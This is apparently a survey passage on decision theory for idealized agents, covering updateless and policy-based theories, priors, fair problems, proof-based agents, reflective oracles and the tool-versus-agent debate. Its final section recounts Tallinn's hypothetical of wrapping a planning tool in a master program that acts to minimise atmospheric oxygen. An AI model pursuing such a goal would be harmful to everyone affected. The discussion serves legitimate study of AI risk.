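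*Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, a forum post, avoids the difficulty by separating the agent in the problem from the person who evaluates it. An updateless agent always takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so it is odd to ask what it would have won by taking both. But an outside observer can compare agents that take one box with agents that take both without contradiction. In the comments, a reader objected that an updateless agent could take both boxes, and the reply was that an agent can only do what its code makes it do.

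The input reading takes the outside view and treats the policy as an input to a function. We can calculate the function's value for two different inputs without contradiction, even though only one will ever be used. The function is hard to find, however. If the world is one large program that includes the agent's own code, that program has no separate input for the policy. Somebody has to work out which parts of the program depend on the agent's policy, including the agent's copies and anyone who predicts it.

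### Changing the policy instead of the action

*Policy-based causal decision theory* is an attempt to create the slot using only ordinary causes. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, adds a point labelled "policy" to the causal graph, with arrows to the agent's action and to anything that predicts it. The expected utility of an action a is then

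EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = "take a in this problem")) × U(o)

In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, the policy affects the prediction, which determines the contents of the closed box. The policy also affects the action. Ordinary causal decision theory uses the same graph but changes only the action, which doesn't affect whether the box contains the million. Changing the policy also changes the prediction, so taking one box has the higher expected utility. Barnett prefers changing the policy to conditioning on it because of cases like toxoplasmosis, where an agent's policy is correlated with an illness that the policy doesn't cause.

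Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a causal agent, changing a whole policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as changing the next action. This looks like the opposite of Barnett's claim, but the two are compatible because the graphs differ. Everitt and colleagues' graph has no separate node for the policy, so they change the policy by changing each action in turn, and each change cuts that action off from the hidden state that the predictor also reads. Barnett's graph does have a policy node. It represents an earlier fact about what kind of agent this is, and the prediction is one of its effects.

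The drawback is that the agent must treat its present choice as settling that earlier fact. Barnett accepts this, and holds that choosing one box now includes choosing to have been the kind of agent that takes one box. The philosopher James Joyce disagrees, holding that a causal agent can wish it had the options of someone who takes one box, but it doesn't have them.

Soares and Fallenstein test a causal agent that chooses policies in a problem they call *retro blackmail*. It resembles their example of the researcher with a computer virus, except that the researcher already has the agent's original source code. The agent can still modify itself to refuse to pay, and it should, because the researcher would foresee the change from the original code and never release the virus. But a causal agent reasons that the modification can't affect the code the researcher already has, and that if that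 code belongs to an agent that pays, the researcher will release the virus anyway. Paying 100 million is then better than losing 150 million, and the agent might even spend 49 million to avoid being modified.

They conclude that choosing policies is not enough, and that the agent must count the logical effects of what its algorithm returns as well as the physical effects. *Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, does this by supposing that the agent's decision function returns a different result. Barnett objects that a mathematical function has only one result for each input, so supposing a different one is supposing a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the worse action brings a fortune. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, because people reason about such cases in practice. Barnett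 grants for the sake of argument that they may be right, but would rather suppose that the agent had a different decision procedure, which is false but possible.

V(π) is the value of following π from the start, so it is a poor guide for an agent that may not have done so. Barnett gives a simpler example, in which an agent is considering a gym membership worth 550 dollars to it. The price is 600 dollars, or 500 for anyone who registered last year. The agent doesn't remember whether it registered and assigns probability p to having done so, which makes signing up worth 100p − 50 dollars. The best complete policy is "register, then sign up", which is worth 50 dollars, so an agent that simply acts out the best complete policy will sign up whatever p is. If p is 0.2, it loses 30 dollars on average. Barnett proposes counting two policies as different only if they differ about the act now under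 consideration.

### Whose prior

V(π) depends on the prior, so the same policy can be good under one prior and bad under another. In counterfactual mugging, let r be the prior probability of heads. The policy of paying has expected utility 100r − 10(1 − r), which is positive only if r is above 1/11. Two agents with the same utility function and equally reliable oracles may therefore act differently if their priors differ.

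McAllister doesn't specify whether these beliefs are the algorithm's or its writers'. In his statement of updateless decision theory, a program's possible histories are those it might produce "so far as the algorithm or its writers know". The difference matters if the writers know something the algorithm doesn't yet know. For example, if they toss Omega's coin before writing the agent and build the result into its prior, the agent will refuse to pay on tails.

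The oracle's answer also depends on the point in time it assumes. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum where the theory began, contrasts the theory with Yudkowsky's earlier *timeless decision theory*. A timeless agent does what it would have committed to given everything it has observed so far, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham uses the beliefs that an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Barnett replies that Meacham gives little reason for an ideally rational agent to use those beliefs. An agent has to consider a time before the prediction to see why one box is the better choice in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't have to forget what it has since learned about boxes and predictors. Barnett's own theory starts from the agent's current beliefs, although it also excludes observations made at certain times.

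Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless decision theory with some reservations, considers the need to choose a prior a drawback of the theory. A causal or evidential agent needs only the beliefs it holds when it chooses. An updateless agent also needs an earlier set of beliefs, which the decision problem doesn't specify. Demski thinks one of the main questions for supporters of the theory is which mathematical truths the prior should already include.

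Suppose that Omega uses a digit instead of a coin. It asks for 10 dollars if the millionth decimal digit of the square root of 2 is odd. If the digit is even, it gives 100 dollars to an agent that would have paid. Under a prior that gives even odds to the two cases, paying is worth 45 dollars. Under a prior that includes all of arithmetic, the digit's actual value has probability 1, so if the digit is odd, paying is worth −10 dollars. The oracle can return either figure without error, because it computes the average under whatever prior it has. The agent or its designer must choose between the two priors.

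A prior can include too many mathematical facts or too few. If it includes all of them, it includes the output of the agent's own algorithm, so every other policy has probability zero. If the world is also described as a single program, the oracle may have nothing to return for those policies. A prior with too few mathematical facts may leave out the connection between the agent and Omega's simulation of it. Suppose the prior treats the simulation as an unrelated program that outputs "pay" half the time. With a fair coin, paying is then worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 50 = 20 and refusing is worth ½ × 50 = 25, so the agent refuses. The prior needs to include the fact that two runs of the same program give the same output, but not what that output is.

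A prior that leaves the digit open raises another problem. If the digit is in fact odd, paying has a positive average only because of the case in which the digit is even, which is mathematically impossible. Someone has to specify what else would be true in that case. Barnett finds the same sort of contradiction in functional decision theory, and Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no fully satisfactory account of such impossible cases yet existed.

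The objection to the oracle model is therefore that it leaves out the hard part of the problem, which is choosing a prior. The oracle does all the work of calculating V(π) from the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't help choose those beliefs, and they can determine the answer. The objection is weaker if the agent already has a prior for other reasons, as in many mathematical models of ideal learners. Demski thinks that needing a prior is a small problem in those models. He considers it a much bigger problem for an agent whose basic concepts change as it learns, because such an agent couldn't have started with probabilities for possibilities it couldn't yet describe. One response he mentions is to make the prior part of the agent's current state, so that it can be revised along with everything else.

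### Fair problems

A decision problem is *fair* if the payoff depends on the agent's policy and not on how the agent chose it. V(π) can be a single number only in a fair problem, because the oracle receives only the policy.

Suppose an agent can follow policy A, worth 10, or policy B, worth 5. If an inspector fines every oracle user 20, both values are 20 too high for a user, but A is still the better policy. If the inspector instead fines only users who then follow A, A is worth -10 to a user and B is still worth 5, so B is better.

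| How the agent chose | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| By consulting an oracle | −10 | 5 |
| In any other way | 10 | 5 |

If the oracle returns the payoffs for an agent that chose without help, the agent learns that V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 5, follows A and gets −10. It would have done better with B. Another agent that picked A by tossing a coin gets 10.

The problem becomes fair again if policies can include consulting the oracle as an action. There are then four policies, and the best is to follow A without consulting the oracle. But an agent can't learn this from the oracle without consulting it. For its answers to account for its own use, an oracle would have to handle worlds that contain it.

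Newcomb's problem is fair under the definition above, although people who favour taking both boxes sometimes say that its predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor fills the opaque box for anyone who would take it alone, whether they decided by careful argument, out of habit or because they dislike transparent boxes.

Barnett considers a harder example, which the philosopher Derek Parfit took from Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Barnett argues that taking the drug, ignoring the threats and letting the robber escape are all parts of the best policy, so a man who chose by policy would do them for good reasons, even though he seems to benefit from choosing badly. He still needs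 the drug, because the robber can't read his policy and needs to see some sign of it.

### Problems that can call an agent but not read it

Demski defines a *decision problem* in a way that makes every problem fair. A *decision point* consists of an agent's beliefs and preferences at some moment, together with the actions open to it. A *decision procedure* is a function that takes a decision point and returns an action. A decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a utility and a record of what happened, possibly with some randomness. While it runs, the problem may call the procedure at different decision points, as often as necessary, and use the actions it returns, but it can't read the procedure's source code.

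Counterfactual mugging fits this definition. The problem tosses a coin and, whichever way it lands, calls the procedure once at the point where Omega has asked for 10 dollars, even though Omega never really asks on heads. It then returns the payoff for that answer and the coin's result. The inspector who fines oracle users doesn't fit, because the problem can't distinguish between two procedures that always return the same actions.

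The definition also gives V(π) a clear meaning for policies that an agent won't follow. If the oracle's prior matches the probabilities in the problem, V(π) is the average utility from running the problem on another procedure that does follow π.

Demski also requires *calibration*, which means that the beliefs a problem gives an agent must match what happens when the agent is in it. Suppose an oracle assumes a fair coin, but Omega's coin lands heads only once in 20 tosses. The oracle returns 45 for paying, while agents that pay lose 4.50 dollars on average. Demski considers it unfair to describe a problem wrongly to an agent and then blame the agent for its answer.

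Calibration depends on which agent faces the problem, and this affects what the toxoplasmosis problem can test. (Demski discusses an older version, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer.) Causal agents always stroke the kitten, so if everyone in the population is a causal agent, stroking can't be more common among the infected. A causal agent that knows what kind of agent it is must therefore either reject the statistics or believe that they don't apply to it. The problem may be a sound test for a mixed population, but not for a population of causal agents.

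In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the small box holds 1,000 dollars. The predictor puts a million dollars in the large box if the agent would leave the small one behind on seeing the large one empty. An agent with that policy never sees the large box empty, so it never has to leave the 1,000 dollars behind. Demski regards this problem as sound, though it might look just as inconsistent as the statistics about kittens. The function can call any procedure with the observation "the large box is empty", and any observation the agent actually makes will be true. A value oracle handles the case in the same way, since a policy includes instructions for histories that never occur.

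The two ways to make the requirement precise treat calls like this one differently. *Observation calibration* compares an agent's beliefs with what is true when the observation really occurs, so it allows a predictor to imagine the agent seeing something that never happens. *Subjective-state calibration* also counts the imagined cases, so an agent that seems to see an empty box must give the right probability to being part of a prediction, with no real box in front of it. Demski finds that the first version favours updateless agents and the second, agents that update. He leans towards the first because it seems to allow more problems, though he is open to the view that the two are equally general.

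Some philosophers reject the calibration requirement. David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, thought that a decision theory should also advise people who are somewhat mistaken about themselves. Demski answers that someone designing an agent has no reason to build in such mistakes. He concedes that calibration is unrealistic, because real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances and standard updating on evidence doesn't guarantee that they will ever become calibrated. He would eventually replace the requirement with results about what an agent can learn over time.

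### Actions, policies and machines

Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, sorts decision theories by what they evaluate. An *action theory* is about choosing the best action, and causal decision theory is the main example. A *policy theory* is about choosing the best policy when the environment may read the policy directly, as Omega does. An *agent theory* is about the best way to build a physical agent, including how much computation it can use.

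The oracle model is a policy theory. Unlike an action theory, it allows the environment to respond to the agent's whole policy, but it ignores everything else about the agent. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that may overheat if it calculates for too long. Two machines could follow the same policy, one using a short program and the other a long one, and only the machine with the long program would overheat. A value oracle returns the same number for both. To tell them apart, the agent would have to ask about complete designs, including circuits and programs, instead of policies.

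Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring have proposed a theory at this third level. They treat an agent as a string of bits inside a larger computer and look for the string that earns the most reward over its lifetime. Wyeth doubts that we can learn much about agents in general from the result, because the best string probably depends on the details of the computer. The best agent in a simulated world with simple rules might look nothing like the best agent in ours. A policy, however, can move from one machine to another as long as both make the same observations and can take the same actions. Wyeth still knows of no practical application for any policy theory. He suspects that such theories do better than causal decision theory only in a narrow range of problems, because outside thought experiments few agents are simple programs that someone can copy exactly.

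## Oracles that must answer questions about their own users

In the problems so far, the environment could respond to the agent's policy but never consulted the oracle. When the environment contains a second agent with the same oracle, it does consult the oracle, and some questions then have no correct answer.

Let W be a program that asks the oracle whether W's expected payoff is at least ½. W returns a payoff of 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, so either answer is wrong. A value oracle, which reports the expected payoff itself, also fails, because W can return 0 if the reported number is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. For example, a reply of 0.3 makes the payoff 1, and a reply of 1 makes it 0.

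W is contrived, but two ordinary agents can create the same difficulty. In *matching pennies*, each of two players shows heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. If the first player predicts that the second will show heads, it shows heads too. But if the second player predicts that, it shows tails, which makes the first player's prediction wrong. The same problem arises if the first player predicts tails, so the players' definite predictions can't both be right. If each player runs a copy of the other's program, each copy must run a copy of its opponent, and neither program ever finishes.

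A stronger oracle doesn't solve the problem. A halting oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs, and a more powerful oracle could answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle. An agent with the more powerful oracle could then predict an agent with a halting oracle, but two agents with the same oracle still couldn't predict each other. For this reason, *Reflective Oracles* rejects halting oracles as a basis for game theory.

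Two approaches keep a single oracle for everyone. In one, agents ask the oracle only what a formal system can prove. In the other, the oracle sometimes answers at random.

### An agent that searches for proofs

The proof-based agent comes from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) by Vladimir Slepnev, who credits the basic idea to himself and Nesov. The world is a program U that contains the agent's program A and returns a utility. Both programs can call a halting oracle, and A has its own source code and U's. The agent also has a *formal system* S, which is a fixed set of axioms, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and rules of proof.

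The agent uses the oracle only to find out whether S proves a given statement. The agent gives the oracle a program that goes through every proof in S and stops if it finds a proof of the statement, then asks whether that program stops. The program never calls the oracle, so a halting oracle can answer the question even when the statement is about A and U, which do call it.

This restriction removes the contradiction in W. Suppose the question in W is whether S *proves* that W yields at least ½, and W again yields 0 for yes and 1 for no. If S had such a proof, W would yield 0 and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only truths, the answer is no and W yields 1. The answer is correct because it means only that no proof exists. However, S cannot prove that W yields at least ½, even though it does.

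The agent chooses as follows.

1. If S proves that A will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a number u such that S proves "if A takes a, then U returns u". If some action has no such number, stop without choosing.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the *chicken rule*, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other to see who swerves. It deals with a problem caused by how logic treats "if": "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. If S could prove that the agent won't take the closed box alone in Newcomb's problem, it could also prove "if A takes the closed box alone, U returns 0". An agent without step 1 might find that proof first and take both boxes, which would leave it 999,000 dollars poorer than taking the closed box alone. The statement would still be true, because the agent never took the closed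 box alone. An earlier version of the theory limited the length of proofs to avoid such cases, but Slepnev objects that nothing in the decision problem determines what the limit should be.

With the rule in place, the agent provably takes one box. The program U calls A twice, once to fill the closed box and once to determine what the agent takes. S can derive from U's code alone that taking only the closed box implies a payoff of 1,000,000 and taking both implies 1,000. The derivation requires only that the two calls return the same result, which they do if the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

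Suppose that S also proved another payoff for taking the closed box, say 42. U can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would also prove that the agent does not take the closed box alone. Step 1 would then make the agent take an action that S had proved it wouldn't take, so S would have proved a falsehood. This can't happen if S is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. The agent therefore finds exactly two payoffs, 1,000,000 and 1,000, and takes the closed box.

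Slepnev's post originally said that the chicken rule would make S inconsistent, and a reader pointed out that the right word was "unsound". A system can be consistent and still prove falsehoods. For example, if arithmetic is consistent, it remains so after one adds the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. The argument above has to take place in a stronger system, such as set theory, because S cannot prove its own soundness.

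S can't prove what the agent will do either. If S proved that the agent takes only the closed box, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take both, and the chicken rule would then make the agent take both. This avoids the problem with conditional probabilities, where the actions a deterministic agent doesn't take have probability zero. This agent is also deterministic, but S can't rule out any of its actions.

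Readers of the post suggested instead that the agent have a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev replied that the agent's copies would then have to act at random together, which is unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

The proof-based agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with an identical copy that has the same payoffs. If A returns a whole policy instead of an action, the same steps select a policy. But the agent makes no choice when S cannot connect every action to a payoff, and Slepnev notes that this often happens in games between players who are not identical. The discussion under the post considers an opponent that cooperates only if S proves that both players make the same move. Slepnev first argued that the agent would find no proofs and the opponent would defect, but he withdrew the argument when a reader found a mistake. The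 discussion offers no method for players with different payoffs. The halting oracle cannot predict machines that use it, so the agent can learn about another oracle user only what S can derive from the code.

### An oracle that may answer at random

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. The machines are programs that can also toss coins, fair or biased. A query (M, p) asks whether machine M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle O is reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every M and every fraction p between 0 and 1:

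- If P(M outputs 1) > p, then O answers yes with probability 1.
- If P(M outputs 0) > 1 − p, then O answers no with probability 1.

In every other case the oracle may answer yes or no with any probability. Its answers to separate queries are independent, even if the queries are identical.

If M always outputs either 0 or 1, the oracle has this freedom only when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, but it has more freedom if M might run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, but it can give either answer in between.

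The definition handles W without contradiction. W queries (W, ½) and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that W outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and W would always output 0. If 1 − q were below ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and W would always output 1. So q must be ½. The expected payoff is then exactly ½, and the oracle may answer at random. Both answers are true because yes means "at least ½" and no means "at most ½".

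A reflective oracle is weaker than a value oracle because it can't return V(π) exactly. An agent can still estimate V(π) as closely as it likes by repeated halving, starting at ½, and ten queries are enough to get within a thousandth. The estimates stay that accurate even if W estimates its own payoff this way and returns 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 if it is below. W's average payoff is then ½, so the first query gets a random answer, and half of the estimates fall just above ½ and half just below.

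### Why reflective oracles exist

*Reflective Oracles* proves that one oracle can satisfy the two conditions for all machines at once, which isn't obvious because every answer may depend on many others. The proof uses a *fixed-point theorem*, a result guaranteeing that some input to a procedure is also one of its possible outputs.

In the case of W, each guess for q, the probability of a yes, determines which values of q the definition would allow if the guess were correct. If the guess is below ½, W outputs 1 more than half of the time, so the only allowed value is 1. If the guess is above ½, the only allowed value is 0. If the guess is exactly ½, every value from 0 to 1 is allowed, including ½ itself. An oracle that had to answer yes or no with certainty could use only 0 or 1, and neither value is allowed when it is the guess.

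The full proof makes such guesses for everything at once. One table lists the probability of a yes for every query, and another lists, for every machine, the probability that it outputs 1. From any pair of tables, the proof derives new ones by letting each machine take a single step:

- A machine that has stopped with output 1 or 0 gets the number 1 or 0.
- A machine whose next step involves no chance gets the number listed for the machine as it will be after that step.
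- A machine that is about to toss a coin or query the oracle gets the average of the numbers listed for the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- A query (M, p) gets the answer yes if the number listed for M is above p, no if it is below p, and any probability of yes if they are equal.

The proof uses Ky Fan's version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers tables with infinitely many entries. The theorem applies because wherever both yes and no are allowed in a table, every mixture of the two is also allowed. It follows that at least one pair of tables is among the pairs derived from it, and the probabilities of yes in that pair define a reflective oracle.

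There may be more than one reflective oracle. Let M be a machine that queries (M, ½) and outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, M always outputs 1, and the answer is correct. Always answering no is also correct, and so is answering yes with probability ½. If M is an environment whose output is the reward, its expected reward may be 1, 0 or ½, depending on the oracle. So the policy, environment and prior may not determine V(π) when the environment uses the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a group of machines ask only about one another, any consistent set of answers for the group can form part of a reflective oracle for all machines.

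### Comparing two policies with one query

An agent can use a reflective oracle to find the better of two policies, π₁ and π₂. It first rescales utility to lie between 0 and 1 and then describes a machine that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the machine simulates the world with π₁ and outputs 1 with a probability equal to the resulting utility. On tails, it simulates the world with π₂ and outputs 1 with a probability equal to one minus the utility. Overall,

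P(output 1) = ½V(π₁) + ½(1 − V(π₂)) = ½ + ½(V(π₁) − V(π₂))

This is above ½ exactly when π₁ has the higher expected utility. The agent queries the machine with p = ½, and follows π₁ if the answer is yes and π₂ if it is no. If the policies tie, the answer may be random, but either choice is equally good.

In counterfactual mugging, utilities run from −10 to 100, so the agent adds 10 to each and divides by 110. Paying then has an expected utility of 0.5 and refusing about 0.09. The machine outputs 1 with probability ½ + ½(0.5 − 0.09), or about 0.70, and the oracle answers yes to paying.

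Finding the best of 128 policies this way takes 127 queries, as it does with any comparison oracle. But a reflective oracle also answers questions about machines that make queries of their own, so a machine can do the whole search. Suppose a machine M compares all the policies, simulates the world with the best one, and outputs 1 with probability equal to the resulting utility. Its overall probability of outputting 1 is then the highest expected utility of any policy. With the single query (M, t), the agent learns whether that maximum is above or below t, which is the kind of question an existence oracle answers. The definition doesn't limit how long M may run, so this works for any finite number of policies.

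### Matching pennies and Nash equilibrium

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* use the same kind of query to choose between two actions. Each agent compares the utility it would get from the two actions, given how the other players will behave. The other players need no special treatment because they are machines in the environment like any others.

In matching pennies, let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player earns s₂ on average by showing heads and 1 − s₂ by showing tails. The machine it asks about therefore outputs 1 with probability

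½ + ½(s₂ − (1 − s₂)) = s₂

So the first player always shows heads if s₂ is above ½ and tails if s₂ is below ½. The second player wants the coins to differ, so the same calculation gives 1 − s₁ for its machine. That player always shows heads if s₁ is below ½ and tails if s₁ is above ½.

If s₂ were above ½, the first player would always show heads. The second would then always show tails, which would make s₂ equal to 0. If s₂ were below ½, the first player would always show tails and the second always heads, which would make s₂ equal to 1. So s₂ must be ½, and a similar argument gives s₁ = ½. All the randomness comes from the oracle, which can answer at random only because each player's two actions have the same expected utility.

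The probabilities change with the payoffs. If the first player earns three times as much for matching on heads as on tails, its two actions are worth the same only if 3s₂ = 1 − s₂. The oracle must therefore answer the second player's query so that the second player shows heads a quarter of the time.

In both versions the players end up in a Nash equilibrium. *Reflective Oracles* proves this for any number of players with two actions each, by showing that their behaviour is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies the definition for their queries. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are rational numbers, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it.

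Many games have several equilibria, and the choice between them depends on the oracle. For example, two drivers who approach each other are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Some reflective oracles make both keep left, others make both keep right, and one makes each driver choose a side at random, so that they crash half of the time. All of these oracles satisfy the definition, which doesn't favour the ones that are better for the drivers.

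### From actions to policies

A Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In one prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the other agent cooperates with probability c, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 3c + (1 − c) = 2c + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever c is, so two copies of the agent in *Reflective Oracles* both defect and get 1 each. Slepnev's agent cooperates with its copy and gets 2, because S can prove that the two programs return the same action.

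The difference comes from what each agent varies when it compares its options. The agent in *Reflective Oracles* is causal, so it varies its own action and leaves the rest of the world, including its copy, unchanged. Reflective oracles don't require agents to compare options this way. If the query describes the world as a function of the agent's policy, and that policy also determines what the copy does, the same kind of query gives cooperating a value of 2 and defecting a value of 1. The oracle evaluates whichever machine the agent describes, so its answers don't show which parts of the world depend on the agent's policy.

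An agent might try to learn this from a probability distribution that covers its own behaviour. The distribution depends on what the agent does, and the agent's choice depends on the distribution, but a reflective oracle can make the two consistent. The world can override the agent's choice at random one time in a hundred to provide evidence about actions the agent seldom chooses. For example, the world might have a hidden state, and the agent might observe a message in an unknown code that depends on both the state and any override.

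To estimate the utility of another action, the agent has to know which override messages come from the same state as the message it received. It can consider every possible way of pairing the messages and use the one with the highest average utility, as estimated before any message arrives. If a pairing makes an action look better than it is, the agent will take that action often, and the distribution will then mostly reflect the action's actual utility.

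This agent still refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. It uses its prior to decide how to estimate the effects of its actions, but it chooses an action after updating on the result of the coin flip.

Random answers also cause a problem for agents that choose whole policies. In Dai's game of the two copies, AB and BA tie, so a reflective oracle, like an oracle with varying errors, may give the copies different answers. If each answer favours AB with probability ½, the copies average 5 dollars each. They would get 10 dollars each if the agent queried the oracle once, before Omega copied it.

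### How hard reflective oracles are to compute

No program can calculate all the answers of a reflective oracle. If one could, a machine could run it to find the probability of a yes to a query about itself, then output the opposite of the likelier answer. But an ordinary computation may be enough for a finite group of queries. *Reflective Oracles* shows how to turn n queries into a game in which the players' equilibrium strategies are the oracle's answers. The machines must ask only about one another and make at most B calls each, which gives a game with n(2B + 1) players. W makes one call, so its game has three players. The first player's probability of choosing "yes" is the oracle's answer, the second represents W's call to the oracle, and the third plays a variant of matching pennies that forces the first two to use the same probability.

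The fixed-point proof for all machines gives no method for finding the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) supplied one in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* by showing that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. A program can keep revising its estimate of each of this oracle's answers and approach the right value, but nobody can tell how close the estimate is at any given moment.

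Their program lists all possible queries. At stage k it considers only the first k queries and gives each a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. At stage 3, for example, each of the three queries has nine possible values, which gives 729 possible tables of answers. The program runs each machine for k steps and rejects any table whose answers conflict with the outputs seen so far. It then extends a surviving table to the next query, changing the earlier answers only slightly, and goes back a stage if no extension works. A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives a table that survives at every stage, so the program never runs out of tables. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the program returns to it only finitely often, and its choice at that stage eventually stops changing.

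Leike and colleagues also prove that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. Suppose a machine runs some program and outputs 1 if the program stops. If the program stops, the oracle must answer yes to a query about the machine with p = ½. If the program runs forever, the machine outputs nothing, so neither condition applies and the oracle may still answer yes.

The proof is by contradiction. If some machine could use any reflective oracle to determine whether a program halts, then a machine with the limit-computable oracle could calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes to a query about the machine itself, and then do the opposite. The machine would not act at random, so the oracle would have to answer with certainty, and its answer would be wrong.

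A halting oracle is enough to calculate the answers of the limit-computable reflective oracle to any precision. The reflective oracle is therefore weaker, but it can answer questions about its own users.

### Priors that include other oracle users

An agent's prior should allow for other agents as capable as itself, but such a prior is hard to construct. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game and update their beliefs about each other. They showed that if each player's prior gives some probability, however small, to what the others actually do, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

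Leike and colleagues give a small example of a set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the set. If the set also includes copying the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside it. A player usually has to be more complicated than the opponents it considers possible.

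Reflective oracles solve the problem for the very large set of all strategies that a machine with the oracle can follow. Such a machine can also simulate a weighted average of all these strategies, so a player can use that average as a prior. The best response needs only the comparison query described above, so it belongs to the set too. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and they supply a proof. They also extend reflective oracles to machines with more than two possible outputs, and show that some of these oracles are limit-computable as well.

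Earlier theorems had suggested that no such set could exist. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every strategy that acts at random, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that always picks an action the random one might take. The oracle's set doesn't satisfy this assumption, because it contains a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle what the t-th machine on a list is likely to do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, and in the round matching its position it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes.

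All this helps only if the players know the game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which the players don't know this. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. The second could win every round by learning the pattern. But if its prior makes it nearly certain that showing tails even once would mean earning nothing ever again, its best policy under that prior is to keep showing heads, and it never finds out that the prior is wrong. An oracle that calculated V(π) from this prior would recommend the same policy.

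Leike and colleagues avoid this with *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and picks again. Agents that do this explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't initially know that other players exist. However, they don't always follow the policy with the highest expected utility under their beliefs.

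These results also assume all the players share one oracle. If one driver's oracle makes both drivers keep left and the other's makes both keep right, each driver expects to pass safely, but they crash. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption for real agents in general. They think it is reasonable for an agent predicting its own behaviour, and suggest more tentatively that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

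## Whether the oracle can construct another agent

The other oracle users in the last section were part of the environment from the start. An agent with a strong enough oracle may also be able to bring new ones into existence. Someone who claims that an oracle can "construct" an agent could mean any of four things:

- *Assembly*: an oracle together with a simple program that acts on its answers is already an agent.
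- *Specification*: the oracle's answers can spell out an agent's program, which somebody could then run.
- *Simulation*: whatever calculates the oracle's answers has to run agents to find out what they would do.
- *Delegation*: the policy with the highest expected utility may be one that builds an agent in the world.

One claim can be true without the others. For example, a clerk who looks up the values of 128 policies in a printed table and follows the best one is part of an assembled agent, even though reading the table requires no simulation.

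### Acting on the answers

The claim about assembly came up in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), an edited transcript and exchange of e-mails between Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky imagined a program that would do for planning in general what Google Maps does for routes. The program would predict the outcome of every possible action from a fixed set of data and keep the action with the highest utility. An agent with a value oracle uses the same loop for policies. The only difference is in the last line, where Karnofsky's program reports the best action instead of taking it.

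Tallinn replied that anyone could connect such a program to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best action and carries that action out. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought this would probably work, but wasn't sure a program that could only send data would achieve as much as a person with money and a body.

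In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) distinguished tools from agents by the last step of their programs. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, whereas an agent executes the action. Programmers can choose either last step wherever the calculation is separate from it. Karnofsky considered it a category error to describe a tool as wanting anything, so he saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user.

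*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a forum question, offers another definition, in which an agent has its own goals and a tool has goals that someone else sets. According to the question, this is hard to apply to machines, because a programmer can give the same utility function to either. It is no easier to apply to a value oracle, because V(π) is defined in terms of U, but the oracle returns V(π) whether or not anyone acts on it.

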